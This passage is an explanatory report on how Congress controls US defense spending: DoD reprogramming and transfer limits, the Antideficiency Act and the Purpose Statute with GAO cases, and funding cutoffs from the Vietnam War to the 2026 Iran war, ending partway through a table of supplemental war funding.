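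The committees had three months before the fiscal year ended and the one-year personnel and operating money expired. In early September, more than nine weeks after the date of the request, members of the appropriations committees did not respond when reporters asked about its status, according to Breaking Defense's *What options does the Pentagon have to cover its mounting FY26 operational costs* (2026). Their silence is not evidence of a refusal, but a long enough delay can have much the same effect, and a committee does not have to explain a delay. Approval in the last days of September leaves DoD little time to use the money.

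Meanwhile, DoD could save some operating money without seeking approval by canceling training exercises. In July, the commander of US Pacific Air Forces said he was reviewing his exercise schedule. Elaine McCusker, a former acting comptroller, told Breaking Defense that approving the reprogramming requests would ease the immediate shortage, especially in personnel, but that DoD would later have to refill the accounts it had drawn on. She also said DoD was close to its ceiling on general transfers.

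### The health research agreement

In early September 2026, Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, disclosed that DoD had signed an agreement that could give it access to billions of dollars from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The money would come from NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases, which has an annual budget of about $7 billion. In a statement quoted by the progressive outlet Common Dreams, DeLauro called the plan a "secretive attempt to siphon research funds." She and Patty Murray, the senior Democrat among Senate appropriators, demanded that the administration terminate it.

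The administration said the agreement would let agencies respond together to health emergencies such as Ebola, and NIH said it concerned a collaboration on medical technologies. It was unclear whether NIH had signed it. Tom Cole, the Republican who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, then said that "not one dollar" had gone from NIH to DoD. His statement indicates that no money had moved by that date, but not that the objections had stopped a transfer or that the agencies had given up the plan.

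The proposed route matters even if no money ever moved through it, because the agreement would not need to go to the four committees as a reprogramming request. DoD's general transfer authority covers only money in the defense act, and Congress funds NIH in a different act. Under an interagency agreement, one agency typically pays another for goods or services. NIH would still have to use its money for the purposes Congress had set. Members learned of the agreement because Democrats on the House committee had pressed the administration for it. Otherwise, the committees might not have heard about it until the money had been spent.

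### Whether to loosen the limits

The case for looser limits is strongest for the thresholds. A $15 million threshold is less than 0.002 percent of the fiscal 2026 defense act. For procurement, it is also lower than the $20 million threshold that applied in fiscal 2019, even before adjusting for inflation. A manager who needs $16 million to fix a problem has to wait for answers from four committees, and the money may expire before they all reply. According to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD’s acquisition reform agenda* (2026), Congress gave DoD some budget flexibility in 2024, but not the wider freedom to move money within accounts that DoD and its supporters had sought.

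The appropriators replied in the fiscal 2026 joint statement that higher thresholds alone were unlikely to improve how programs perform. They offered no evidence, but higher thresholds would indeed not have solved the larger problem of 2026, because much of the June request involved moves between accounts, which need approval at any size, and its largest items ran to hundreds of millions of dollars.

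Raising the annual ceiling would help with large transfers, but the case for doing so is weaker. DoD used, on average, less than half of its combined transfer limit in fiscal 2016 and 2017. In fiscal 2020, a single border transfer used 63 percent of that year's limit. The ceiling tends to constrain DoD when it is paying for something large that Congress did not fund, which is when Congress has most reason to want a say. Congress can also allow additional transfers for a particular emergency, as it did in 2020 when it let DoD transfer $10.5 billion of pandemic money under a separate law.

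A reasonable compromise would raise the thresholds with inflation, keep the ceiling, and have the committees answer complete requests within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days. DoD would have to send its full justification with the request, as the appropriators have asked, and the committees could no longer refuse a request by letting the fiscal year run out.

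## The Purpose Statute and the Antideficiency Act

Two statutes limit how officials use money more firmly than committee approval, which is only a custom. The Purpose Statute, section 1301 of Title 31 of the US Code, lets agencies apply appropriations "only to the objects for which the appropriations were made" unless another law provides otherwise. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit more money than Congress has provided or to commit money before Congress provides it. The Purpose Statute carries no penalty of its own, but an official who willfully violates the Antideficiency Act can go to prison.

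### Coercive deficiencies

In the nineteenth century, departments often spent a year's appropriation in a few months and then asked for more, and Congress had to pay or let the work stop. In 1843 a congressman complained that the Navy Secretary had received $1 million for certain purposes and hired enough workers to use up $2 million, so that Congress would take the blame for dismissing them. The Congressional Research Service cites this complaint in its account of the Antideficiency Act and calls the result a "coercive deficiency".

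Congress passed the first part of the Antideficiency Act in 1870 to stop agencies from spending more than their appropriations, but they continued to do so for decades. In fiscal 1905 the Navy used up its appropriation in less than six months, partly because it had spent $500,000 on gun sights from money it ordinarily used to maintain ships. The Purpose Statute and the Antideficiency Act work together because spending on the wrong object can help cause a deficiency, as it did here.

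In 1884, temporary workers at the Indian Office, which had no money for their wages, asked Congress to pay them for work they had already done. Congress paid them, but it also generally barred agencies from accepting voluntary services in future.

### The test for an expense

Congress cannot list everything an agency will need to buy, so an appropriation also covers expenses that its purpose reasonably requires. GAO has no precise formula for deciding which expenses qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it takes each case through three steps:

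1. The expense must have a reasonable, logical relationship to the purpose of the appropriation.
2. No law may prohibit the expense.
3. No other appropriation may provide for it more specifically.

The Army can therefore use research money to buy fuel for a test range because the tests need it, even though Congress never mentioned fuel. It cannot use that money to buy fuel for ordinary training, which the operating account covers, or to supplement the operating account's fuel budget.

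GAO gives agencies considerable room on the first step, objecting only when the link between the expense and the purpose is too remote for a reasonable exercise of discretion. It applied this standard in *Department of Defense* (2026), an August 26 decision on two missile-defense radars. From fiscal 2018 through 2022, Congress designated research money for a radar in Hawaii, and DoD spent it on items including radar components, software and environmental reviews. Congress then stopped funding the project. In January 2024 DoD began moving the surplus parts to a facility that would modify them for a radar on Guam. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that it had provided the money for Hawaii and that DoD should have given notice of the change under the transfer rules.

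GAO cleared DoD because each year DoD had committed at least 98 percent of the Hawaii research money to the Hawaii radar and had used separate Guam money to modify the parts. Congress had also told DoD to draw on existing programs to speed up the Guam system. Since no money had changed purpose, DoD had nothing to transfer or reprogram. GAO added that the Hawaii amounts had been legally binding in only three of the five years, when Congress provided more than DoD had requested.

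The decision seems right, but it shows a limit of the Purpose Statute, which governs how officials spend money but hardly limits how they use what they buy. GAO relied heavily on DoD's own account of which funds had paid for what, though contracting records supported it. The decision came 21 months after GAO first wrote to DoD, too late for the committee to influence the move.

### When a purpose error becomes a violation

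An office that charges an expense to the wrong account can often correct its books if the right account still has money from the right year. If it does not, the office has committed more than Congress provided for the purpose, and the error becomes an Antideficiency Act violation.

The Defense Acquisition University, which trains DoD's buyers, gave current-year money for unspecified building repairs to a unit of Federal Prison Industries, a government enterprise that handled the contracting. The unit "parked" the money until specific projects came up. By then the money had expired, but officials used it for new work anyway. They should have used money from the years in which the work arose. When the university tried to correct the charges, it did not have enough money from those years, and it reported an Antideficiency Act violation of $4.9 million.

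An agency can violate the Antideficiency Act without any accounting error if it breaches a prohibition or cap set by Congress. GAO reasons that if Congress forbids a use of money, the amount available for that use is zero, so any obligation exceeds it. In fiscal 2017, for example, the Labor Department moved $498,095 into a grant program for women in apprenticeships without first notifying the appropriations committees. Its appropriation act made money unavailable for a move of that size without advance notice, so the department had to report a violation of the Act. Congress could attach the same consequence to more of DoD's reprogramming rules by writing notice periods into law.

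GAO and the Justice Department disagree about where Congress has to write a condition on spending for a breach of it to violate the Antideficiency Act. GAO counts conditions in any statute, while the Justice Department counts only those in the act that provides the money. Under the Justice Department's reading, officials who ignore a condition in another statute still break the law, but they do not face the Antideficiency Act's penalties, and their agency does not have to report a violation under it.

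### From discovery to discipline

The Army National Guard lets its state units commit money for bonuses from a centrally managed account. In fiscal 2021 and 2022, the computer system that tracked these commitments failed for long periods, but the units kept making them. As a result, the Guard exceeded its $8.66 billion personnel appropriation by $60 million in 2021 and its $9.02 billion appropriation by $42 million in 2022.

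The Army's investigation concluded that a former assistant director for personnel should have tightened controls after the system failed, but found no willful violation. The Guard's director gave the official verbal counseling. In January 2025 DoD's comptroller reported the case to the president and both chambers of Congress, with a copy to GAO, as the Act requires. By then, the official was a senior adviser on military personnel in the office of an assistant secretary of the Army.

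DoD thus investigated its own violation and chose the discipline. GAO publishes summaries of such reports but doesn't audit them or give an opinion on the punishment. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) contains nine reports from across the government, including the Guard and university cases, which together came to about $107 million. In fiscal 2024, GAO also received nine reports, two of them from DoD. Two reports a year from an organization of DoD's size could mean that its controls work well or that it misses most violations.

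The dollar amount of a violation is a poor guide to its seriousness. The largest in the fiscal 2025 compilation, $4.88 billion, occurred at the Export-Import Bank, whose board approved a loan in the last days of one fiscal year although the bank had planned to fund it with money apportioned for the next. The verbal counseling was the only discipline recorded in the nine summaries. Several of the responsible officials had retired or left, including the two at the Defense Acquisition University.

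An agency can suspend or dismiss an official for any violation of the Antideficiency Act. A willful violation is a felony that carries up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both, and prosecutors have five years to bring a case. Kogan (2025), a former budget official in the Biden administration, writes in *How Trump Violated the Law to Pay the Military* that Congress set the fine in 1906 and that it would be about $185,000 today if it had kept up with inflation. Kogan also writes that no one has ever been prosecuted under the Act.

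### The Bergdahl exchange

On May 31, 2014, DoD sent five detainees from Guantanamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier held by the Taliban. The defense appropriation act barred DoD from spending money on such transfers unless it complied with a section of the authorization act, which required 30 days' notice to several congressional committees. DoD dated its notice with the day of the transfer.

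GAO's *Department of Defense* (2014) concluded that DoD broke the appropriation act by spending $988,400 from the Army's operating account on an unannounced transfer. It also concluded that DoD broke the Antideficiency Act, because no money was available for such a transfer.

DoD argued that the transfer was lawful once the Defense Secretary had made the security findings that the authorization act required, even if he gave no notice. GAO answered that the appropriation act required compliance with the whole section. DoD also argued that the notice rule was unconstitutional in this case because it would have interfered with the president's duty to protect service members and other Americans abroad. This was the stronger argument, since a prisoner exchange might well collapse during a 30-day wait. GAO declined to consider it, saying that it does not rule on whether enacted laws are constitutional.

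GAO told DoD to report the violation. According to Motherboard, DoD's press secretary replied that the recovery was lawful and that the administration had consulted the Justice Department first. The Justice Department would also have decided whether to prosecute anyone, and it could hardly have charged officials for following its own advice.

### Exceptions and the Feed and Forage Act

The Antideficiency Act stops most government work when appropriations lapse, but agencies have only read it that way since 1980, when the Attorney General concluded that it required them to shut down. Before then, they put off hiring and travel during a lapse and otherwise kept working, expecting Congress to approve the costs later. Apart from work funded by unexpired money, agencies may now continue only work that addresses emergencies that imminently threaten life or property, supports the president's constitutional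 duties, or involves obligations that another statute permits.

One such statute is the Feed and Forage Act, which lets DoD contract for clothing, food, forage, fuel, quarters, transportation and medical supplies without enough money to pay for them, up to the needs of the current year. If a force abroad runs short of fuel in August, DoD can order more. The supplier then has a legal claim on the government, but DoD can't pay until Congress provides the money. By that time the troops may have burned the fuel, and Congress has little choice but to pay. Congress has therefore accepted, for these supplies, the coercive deficiency that it passed the Antideficiency Act to prevent. The Feed and Forage Act does not cover weapons, ammunition or wages.

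### Research money for troop pay

Federal law entitles service members to pay whether or not Congress has appropriated it, so when funding lapsed on October 1, 2025, DoD could keep them on duty and owe them their wages. But the one-year accounts that normally paid them had expired. Lawmakers had passed special bills to pay troops in earlier shutdowns. This time a House bill never reached a vote because Speaker Mike Johnson had not reconvened the House since September 19, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

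On October 15, 2025, the first payday of the shutdown, President Trump ordered DoD to pay the troops from any remaining funds with a "reasonable, logical relationship" to military pay, wording similar to the first step of GAO's necessary expense test. DoD used $8 billion in unexpired research money from fiscal 2025. *Pentagon transfers $8B in R&D funds to pay troops amid government shutdown* (Bertuca, 2025) cites congressional staff as saying that DoD had not sent Congress an above-threshold reprogramming request by then.

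The White House made its legal case in talking points, and a senior official expanded on it in Roll Call's *Trump’s military pay move puts Congress in the back seat on spending*. The official said that research needs personnel, and the White House added that troops who could not meet their household needs could not make good use of new technology. The administration accepted that DoD normally has to pay wages from the personnel accounts, but argued that once those accounts had lapsed, they no longer existed in law and DoD could use more general funds. The official said the payments did not violate the Antideficiency Act because the research accounts plainly had money in them, and also invoked the president's duty as commander in chief to defend the country.

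A specific appropriation rules out using general ones for the same purpose because Congress, by naming a sum, presumably meant to spend no more than that. Congress had not yet named a sum for military pay in fiscal 2026, so the administration could argue that this presumption did not apply to the lapsed accounts. The Congressional Research Service called the argument apparently novel and said it was unclear whether any Attorney General or Comptroller General had ever endorsed it. Oddly, the argument would let the executive draw on other accounts for an activity that Congress refuses to fund, but not for one that it funds.

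The link between research and pay is even weaker. A research account might reasonably cover the wages of soldiers who test equipment, but Trump's order applied to active-duty personnel generally. If the payments failed the purpose test, the research funds were not available for them, and DoD also violated the Antideficiency Act.

Kogan makes this case and explains why DoD could not transfer the money. The law allowed transfers only between accounts in the same act, and the personnel accounts in the fiscal 2025 act had expired, so research money moved into them would have become unusable too. An administration official acknowledged this restriction. DoD therefore paid wages directly from research accounts.

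The White House cited earlier presidents who had spent without clear authority. Kogan replied that most of these examples predated the Antideficiency Act, and that in three of the four later ones Congress had approved the spending afterwards because it did not think the president could act alone. William Hoagland, a longtime Republican budget aide in the Senate, called Trump's budget moves "without precedent". The Independent reported that experts saw at least three likely violations in the use of the research money and a private gift for troop pay. But few elected officials wanted to oppose paying soldiers.

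Neither GAO nor any court appears to have ruled on the payments. The soldiers had no reason to sue, and a researcher who sued over lost funding might have to show that he or she would definitely have received the money.

### Who the Act restrains

Since 1980, officials have shut down much of the government whenever funding lapsed, including in 2025, although none of them had seen a prosecution under the Act. Most seem to comply because their lawyers and superiors tell them to, and few would want their name in a violation report. Some agencies also report small mistakes. The National Science Foundation reported that it had spent $38,667 on equipment and upgrades for its director's office without giving Congress the required notice.

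Senior officials are much harder to hold to account. During the shutdown of 2018–2019, an under secretary at the Agriculture Department ordered staff in county offices back to work. GAO concluded in June 2020 that this had violated the Act, but the department did not report the $53 million violation until January 2025. By then the five-year limit for prosecution had passed, and the summary of the department's report mentions no discipline.

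GAO can investigate and publish its conclusions, but it cannot prosecute or discipline officials. In 2026 it found that the funding the Energy Department listed did not match what Congress had provided. According to E&E News' *DOE spent money not appropriated by Congress*, GAO could say only that the department should report a violation if it had spent too much. GAO also considers it illegal for a president to propose canceling money so late in the year that it expires before Congress acts. But in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to block such a move against $4.9 billion in foreign aid, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*.

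Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies in March 2026 that GAO's views were "not binding". He had said the previous September that GAO "shouldn't exist" (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*). Congress still benefits from GAO's findings but has to act on them itself.

The Act can restrain a president if the officials who must commit and pay out the money refuse to break the law. The troop payments show how weak this protection is when the order comes from the president. An official who follows a presidential memorandum that includes a legal argument can plausibly deny willful wrongdoing, and the president can pardon anyone a later administration might charge. Kogan wants new civil penalties and a broader right to sue. The right to sue seems more important, because a president can protect the officials who carried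 out his orders as long as only the executive branch can enforce the penalties.

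## Forbidding or refusing money to stop a military operation

A legislature that wants to end a military operation can forbid the executive to spend any money on it or decline to vote new money for it. American politicians call both "defunding" a war. A ban is much harder to pass than a refusal, but also much harder for the executive to work around. Congress has tried each several times since 1970, most recently over the 2026 war with Iran.

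### How a ban differs from a refusal

A spending prohibition bars officials from using funds for a named activity. Because the prohibition must be enacted as law, a president who wants a military operation to continue can veto it, and opponents of a war rarely have the votes to override him. They therefore attach the ban to a bill the president needs. Once the ban is law, an official who spends money on the operation anyway violates the Antideficiency Act.

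Congress can refuse money without passing a law, so the president has nothing to veto. Either chamber can decline to pass a funding bill, and 41 senators are enough to block one because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate.

If Congress refuses to fund an operation, DoD can still use the money and weapons it already has. Suppose a bombing campaign begins in March and Congress appropriates nothing for it. The year's personnel accounts cover the crews' wages, and operating accounts that are not tied to any particular country cover fuel and spare parts. The missiles come from stocks that DoD bought years ago, and it needs no new appropriation to fire them. If the operating accounts run low, DoD can cancel exercises, put off repairs, move money between budget lines or order fuel on credit under the Feed and Forage Act. The executive chooses what to cut, and it will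 probably cut the war last. The new fiscal year begins in October, and the regular budget then replenishes the accounts unless Congress refuses that too.

### Indochina, 1970 to 1973

President Richard Nixon sent ground troops into Cambodia in the spring of 1970 and withdrew them by the end of June. On June 30 the Senate voted 58 to 37 for an amendment by John Sherman Cooper and Frank Church to cut off money for American forces there. The House rejected it, but a narrower version became law in January 1971. That law barred using any appropriated funds to introduce ground troops into Cambodia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations*. Nixon did not repeat the invasion, but the ban did not cover bombing, which continued for another two and a half years.

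On May 10, 1973, after a cease-fire in Vietnam, the House voted 219 to 188 to refuse to let DoD transfer money to pay for bombing Cambodia. Defense Secretary Elliot Richardson had indicated that the bombing could go on without the transfer, and it did. Congress then put an immediate ban into a supplemental appropriation, which adds money during the year outside the regular annual bill. Nixon vetoed it on June 27. The House voted 241 to 173 to override the veto, 35 votes short of the required two-thirds.

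But the fiscal year then ended on June 30, and Nixon needed new funding laws to keep the government running. He accepted a ban that would begin on August 15, and the bombing stopped that day. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970 Involving U.S. Military Forces* quotes the ban, under which "no funds herein or heretofore appropriated may be obligated or expended" from that date on American combat in, over or off the shores of North Vietnam, South Vietnam, Laos or Cambodia. The word "heretofore" extended the ban to money that Congress had already provided, which a refusal to provide more would not have affected. Naming the countries also left officials little to interpret.

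The delay allowed American aircraft to bomb Cambodia for six more weeks, and a federal appeals court that heard a challenge to the bombing took the compromise as a sign that Congress had approved it until the cutoff. The ban made no exception for rescues. When Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the Mayaguez, in May 1975, President Gerald Ford sent marines and aircraft against them on his authority as commander in chief. He suffered no penalty for it. Later drafters have usually included exceptions for self-defense and evacuation, which keep a ban workable but also give a president terms to interpret too broadly.

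### Bans that presidents accepted

In 1975 the CIA was secretly arming two factions in Angola's civil war against a third that had Soviet and Cuban support. In December the Senate voted 54 to 22 to bar money in the defense appropriation act for any activity involving Angola except gathering intelligence. The House agreed in January 1976 by 323 to 99. President Ford opposed the ban but signed the act, which funded all of the Defense Department for a fiscal year that was already more than seven months old. The covert program wound down, and a broader ban on aid to Angolan fighters lasted from later that year until Congress repealed it in 1985. Congress could end the program without bringing any American troops home, but members had to know about it first. Officials can also respond to a ban on one source of money by looking for another, as they did after the Boland Amendments restricted aid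 to Nicaraguan rebels in the 1980s.

Somalia, often cited as a successful cutoff, is weak evidence that a ban can end an operation against a president's wishes, because President Bill Clinton had already chosen the end date. After a battle in Mogadishu killed 18 American soldiers in October 1993, Clinton announced that the troops would leave by March 31, 1994. The Senate then voted 76 to 23 to end funding on the same date, with an exception for a small force to protect Americans. The final law, which Clinton signed on November 11, also approved using combat troops to protect United Nations units in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service. The ban made it harder for Clinton to change his mind, and the forces left on time.

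The ban on bringing Guantanamo detainees to the United States directly opposed a president's policy, and it has lasted. President Barack Obama ordered the prison closed within a year of taking office in January 2009. That May the Senate voted 90 to 6 to remove the $80 million he wanted for the closure and to bar spending to move detainees to American soil. Every year since fiscal 2011, Congress has banned all such transfers, even for trial. Obama objected in writing but signed the bills because each also covered much of the rest of defense policy or spending. The number of detainees fell from about 240 to 41 during his presidency, mostly because he could still send them to other countries, subject to conditions such as the notice that DoD failed to give before the Bergdahl exchange.

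A president could hardly have evaded the ban quietly, because bringing a detainee to an American prison takes a plane, guards and a cell, and officials cannot plausibly call it something else. The ban also kept things as they were, whereas stopping a war means changing what thousands of people are already doing, usually under fire.

### Iraq and the troops in the field

Congress tried to use a spending bill to force a withdrawal from Iraq in 2007, when well over 100,000 American troops were there. The House voted 218 to 208 and the Senate 51 to 46 for a $124 billion supplemental that ordered the withdrawal to begin by October 1. The goal was to finish within 180 days, after which troops could stay only for limited purposes such as protecting diplomats and training Iraqi forces. President George W. Bush vetoed the bill on May 1. The House voted 222 to 203 to override him, far short of two-thirds,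 and before the end of the month Congress approved the war money without a withdrawal date.

The usual explanation is that legislators will not defund troops in the field. Soldiers would feel a shortage before the president changed his policy, and if he left them in place while the money ran low, many voters would blame the members who had refused the money. Each side can accuse the other of endangering the troops, but the president controls where they are.

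Supporters of dated cutoffs reply that Congress can pay for the troops until a fixed day, and for their journey home. This answers the concern about the soldiers' safety, and the deadlines of 1973 and 1994 both passed without leaving a force stranded. Opponents say that if there is a date, the enemy knows how long to wait, which was one of Bush's objections. That is a real drawback if the war can still be won, but a much smaller one if the president has already decided to leave.

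A dated cutoff does not get around the veto, though. After Bush's veto, Democrats could still have refused to pass any war money, but they would have been accused of abandoning the troops, which the withdrawal date was meant to avoid. Nixon was in a weaker position in 1973 because American ground troops had already left Vietnam, so Congress could threaten to hold up his funding without seeming to abandon an army.

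### Fighting Iran on the ordinary budget

In July 2019 the House voted to prohibit funding for military operations against Iran unless they were in self-defense or Congress had approved them. Taipei Times' *US House votes to curb Trump power for war with Iran* (2019) reports that 27 Republicans supported the prohibition. A similar measure failed in the Senate, and the final defense bill left the House prohibition out.

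On February 28, 2026, President Trump began a campaign of air strikes on Iran without authorization from Congress. He repeatedly said it would end within weeks, but it was still going on in July, after a ceasefire had collapsed, and DoD was paying for it largely from accounts meant for a year of ordinary operations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Pentagon, sinking billions into Iran, is quickly running short on cash* (2026) cites two congressional aides who expected parts of the Navy's and Air Force's operating budgets to run out by the end of July. DoD was limiting or canceling exercises and using maintenance money to cover the gap. On July 21, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the cost of the war at $37.5 billion, up from an earlier figure of $29 billion, and asked senators for another $67 billion. Schifrin and Sagalyn, reporting for PBS News Hour, quote Senator Susan Collins, who chairs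 the Appropriations Committee, on "near-term solvency challenges" in some of the services.

The pressure continued into September. NOTUS's *Officer Ousters, a Cash Crunch and Iran Attacks* reports that the Navy's top officer estimated a shortfall of $6 billion to $8 billion for Iran costs alone. Ships were also staying at sea longer than planned, which raises later maintenance costs. Congress then passed a continuing resolution that funded the government until December 11, largely at existing levels. Congress refused to include the extra war money, but the new fiscal year gave DoD fresh operating accounts, the kind that had paid for the war since February.

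The refusal did do some harm, mostly to training and upkeep. It also gave members some leverage to get information from DoD, which had missed a House panel's deadline for details of the war's cost and had not shared how many precision weapons it had left. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Representative Betty McCollum, the panel's senior Democrat, as saying, "We need to know what we're purchasing and why we're purchasing it." But the strikes continued, and DoD's estimate of the war's cost reached $48.3 billion by November 13.

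Opponents of the war also tried to stop it with war powers resolutions, which direct the president to withdraw forces. These would not have gone to him for signature, so by the reasoning of *INS v. Chadha* they probably could not bind him either. WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran* calls the effort mostly symbolic. The Senate approved a resolution on June 23, according to WTOP News' *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). Republican senators reversed the approval a day later, after Trump berated them at a closed lunch.

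| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | House | War powers resolution | Passed |
| June 23 | Senate | War powers resolution | Passed, then reversed |
| July | House | War powers resolution | Passed |
| July 22 | House | $95 billion budget plan | Passed, 216–214 |
| September | House | War powers resolution | Passed, 220–204 |
| September | Senate | War powers resolution | Failed |
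| November 19 | Senate | War powers resolution | Failed, 48–51 |

Two Republicans who voted no in November preferred to act through the budget. According to Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026), Thom Tillis said he would express his position through "the actions on funding the war effort", and Josh Hawley indicated that he could support ending money for offensive operations. Their votes would have brought the total to 50. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand was planning an amendment to the next funding bill that needed 51, according to WXXI News' *Gillibrand seeks to block Iran war funding ahead of shutdown deadline* (2026). It would have barred new money for offensive operations and withheld Hegseth's travel funds until DoD reported on the war's effect on readiness. The travel funds were a very small sum, but Hegseth could not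 have shifted that cut to a training budget.

### What happened to the $95 billion package

The House plan of July 22 relied on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain fiscal laws by simple majority. Every Democrat opposed the plan. Ynet's *House Republicans pass $95 billion Iran war budget package* (2026) lists $60 billion for DoD, $13 billion for other national security needs, $12 billion for farmers affected by tariffs and $10 billion connected to voting law changes. The Inquirer described the measure as a framework, so Congress would have had to pass another bill to provide the money.

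The Senate never got that far, because by September the plan was stuck there for lack of votes. In November, after losing their majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January, Republicans discussed a new party-line package of up to $350 billion for defense. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said on November 18 that it was still an "open question" whether he had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. Santaliz (2026) reports in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* that House Republicans thought the new plan had no chance without offsetting spending cuts. Later that month, Thune said he did not see a clear path, Lynch reports in *Republicans finally surrender as their last hope flames out*.

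Democrats could not have blocked a reconciliation bill on their own. Republicans who disliked the debt, the process or the war did much to block it, and few of them had to cast a recorded vote against money for the troops.

### The proposed ban on offensive operations

Republicans now needed Democratic votes for the weapons money and for the stopgap due by December 11. On December 1 Democratic senators Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley offered Democratic support for some of the money to replace munitions if the stopgap included a clause to "prohibit the use of funds for the use of force against Iran" until Congress authorized it. *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026) quotes the clause from a draft. An earlier Duckworth amendment to the annual defense authorization bill had failed along party lines, according to *Senate Democrats to present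 proposal to end Iran war funding* (Jewish Insider, 2026). Attaching the ban to a funding bill gave Republicans, and possibly Trump, a reason to accept it.

The new proposal allowed defense against Iranian attacks, intelligence work, evacuations and some help to allies. Duckworth was open to $48 billion, about what DoD said the war had cost, while the administration wanted about $70 billion, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats push plan to condition supplemental defense funds* (2026). Being open to that funding was a considerable concession for opponents of the war, because restocking missiles would also make the next campaign easier to fight.

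Its effect would depend heavily on which money it covered. Truthout's *Democrats Unveil Language to Cut Off Funding for “Offensive” Strikes on Iran* reports that it would apply to the stopgap and other funding bills. Banner and Backbone's *Nine Senate Democrats Move to Defund the Iran War by Dec. 11* (2026), a partisan newsletter, notes that Breaking Defense described it as applying only to money in the stopgap. If the narrower account is right, DoD could keep using unexpired money from earlier acts, including what remained of the 2025 reconciliation law. The 1973 drafters avoided this problem by using the word "heretofore" to cover money already appropriated. Senator Peter Welch warned that the president could move funds within DoD and that opponents might eventually have to sue. The border barrier cases left it unclear who can bring such a suit.

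The other dispute was over which operations count as offensive. The administration has described most of its operations against Iran as defensive. Republican Senator John Kennedy therefore called the amendment "a fiction" that would restrict very little, and said Republicans could accept it if Democrats dropped the clause on the naval blockade of Iranian ports. The sponsors had named the blockade as a use of force, which would make it much harder for the administration to call it defensive. Jamal Abdi of the National Iranian American Council argued that without that clause, Iran would challenge the blockade and Trump would answer with "defensive strikes".

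Kennedy's description of the amendment seems wrong for the draft, which bans force in general and then lists exceptions. It would be fair for a compromise that banned only "offensive" operations and let the administration decide which those were. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat who supported the amendment, raised the harder problem that the president's constitutional power to defend the country makes any limit difficult to enforce, according to Hindustan Times' *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits*.

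By the evening of December 3 the parties had not reached a final agreement. Kennedy told Jewish Insider that senators were "90% there" and waiting for the White House, and claimed that Democrats had backed away from the blockade clause (*Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems*, 2026). Kaine said that Democrats were united behind the Duckworth amendment, but they would now accept either its inclusion in the bill or a separate Senate floor vote. A day earlier he had said that a vote alone would not be enough. A separate vote could easily fail. In the House, Appropriations chairman Tom Cole had already ruled out sending Trump anything he would not sign, according to Anews' *Senate Republicans consider Iran war funding limits to avert shutdown* (2026).

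The December 11 funding deadline threatened the war less than it threatened the rest of the government. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on House Appropriations, said that "shutting the government down does not end the war". DoD entered the 2025 lapse with hundreds of billions of dollars in unexpired funds, which supports her claim. Trump said that money for the campaign would last until about the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Congress in talks to restrict military funding against Iran*. Negotiators were discussing a stopgap into late March. Unless it banned spending on the war, the stopgap would probably fund the war past Trump's date, and the new Democratic majorities would have to wait until spring for another funding deadline to use against him.

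## War supplementals, contingency funds and reconciliation

The Iran war money that Congress was still debating in December 2026 would come in a supplemental, on top of the regular annual bill. Congress passed its first supplemental in 1818 and has relied on them since for costs that are hard to plan for, such as wars, hurricanes and sudden rises in fuel prices. Since 2001, presidents and Congress have also funded a good deal of ordinary defense work outside the annual bill.

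Members usually examine a supplemental less closely than the base budget, DoD's regular request for its planned costs. They have less time because troops may already be fighting, and DoD tends to explain the request in less detail. The money may also go into accounts that give DoD more choice in how to spend it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress at first provided general defense-wide sums and did not assign war money to particular services until fiscal 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overseas Contingency Operations Funding*. Another attraction of supplementals is that, under a 1985 budget law, money does not count toward spending limits if Congress and the president both designate it as an emergency requirement. The law describes an emergency as sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary, but it does not list the activities that qualify.

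A department can also request too little in its base budget because it expects a supplemental to make up the difference. Critics have long warned of this, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Funding for Overseas Contingency Operations and Its Impact on Defense Spending* (2018).

### From Korea to Iraq

Before 2001, the costs of a long war soon moved into the base budget. Supplementals provided more than two-thirds of DoD's money in fiscal 1951, the first year of the Korean War, but by 1953 they no longer funded that war. During the Vietnam War, they peaked at 19 percent of DoD's budget in 1966 and ended by 1970.

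The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq departed from this pattern. The Bush administration said the fighting would be short, so Congress paid for it with emergency supplementals. When the fighting continued, DoD kept budgeting for it through a series of temporary measures. It declined to publish estimates for future years, arguing that the costs depended too much on military success to forecast.

DoD also shifted war funding toward major equipment, which made up 8 percent of it in 2004 and 23 percent in 2005. In 2006 DoD's leaders let the services use war funds to buy more advanced equipment than they had lost and to train units before deployment. The Army sent every Abrams tank it had deployed through a modernization program instead of ordinary maintenance. From 2005 to 2009 the war budget covered about $1.6 billion of that program, or 46 percent. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that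 without this money, spending on the program would not have reached the same total until 2016. Tanks came back from Iraq damaged, so part of this spending was a real war cost. But a modernized tank stays in service for years after a war and needs upkeep from the base budget.

The table shows how much Congress provided to DoD each year, unadjusted for inflation, for emergencies and for the operations that followed the 2001 attacks.

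| Fiscal year | $ billion | Fiscal year | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 22.9 | 2011 | 158.8 |
| 2002 | 16.9 | 2012 | 115.1 |
| 2003 | 72.5 | 2013 | 82.0 |
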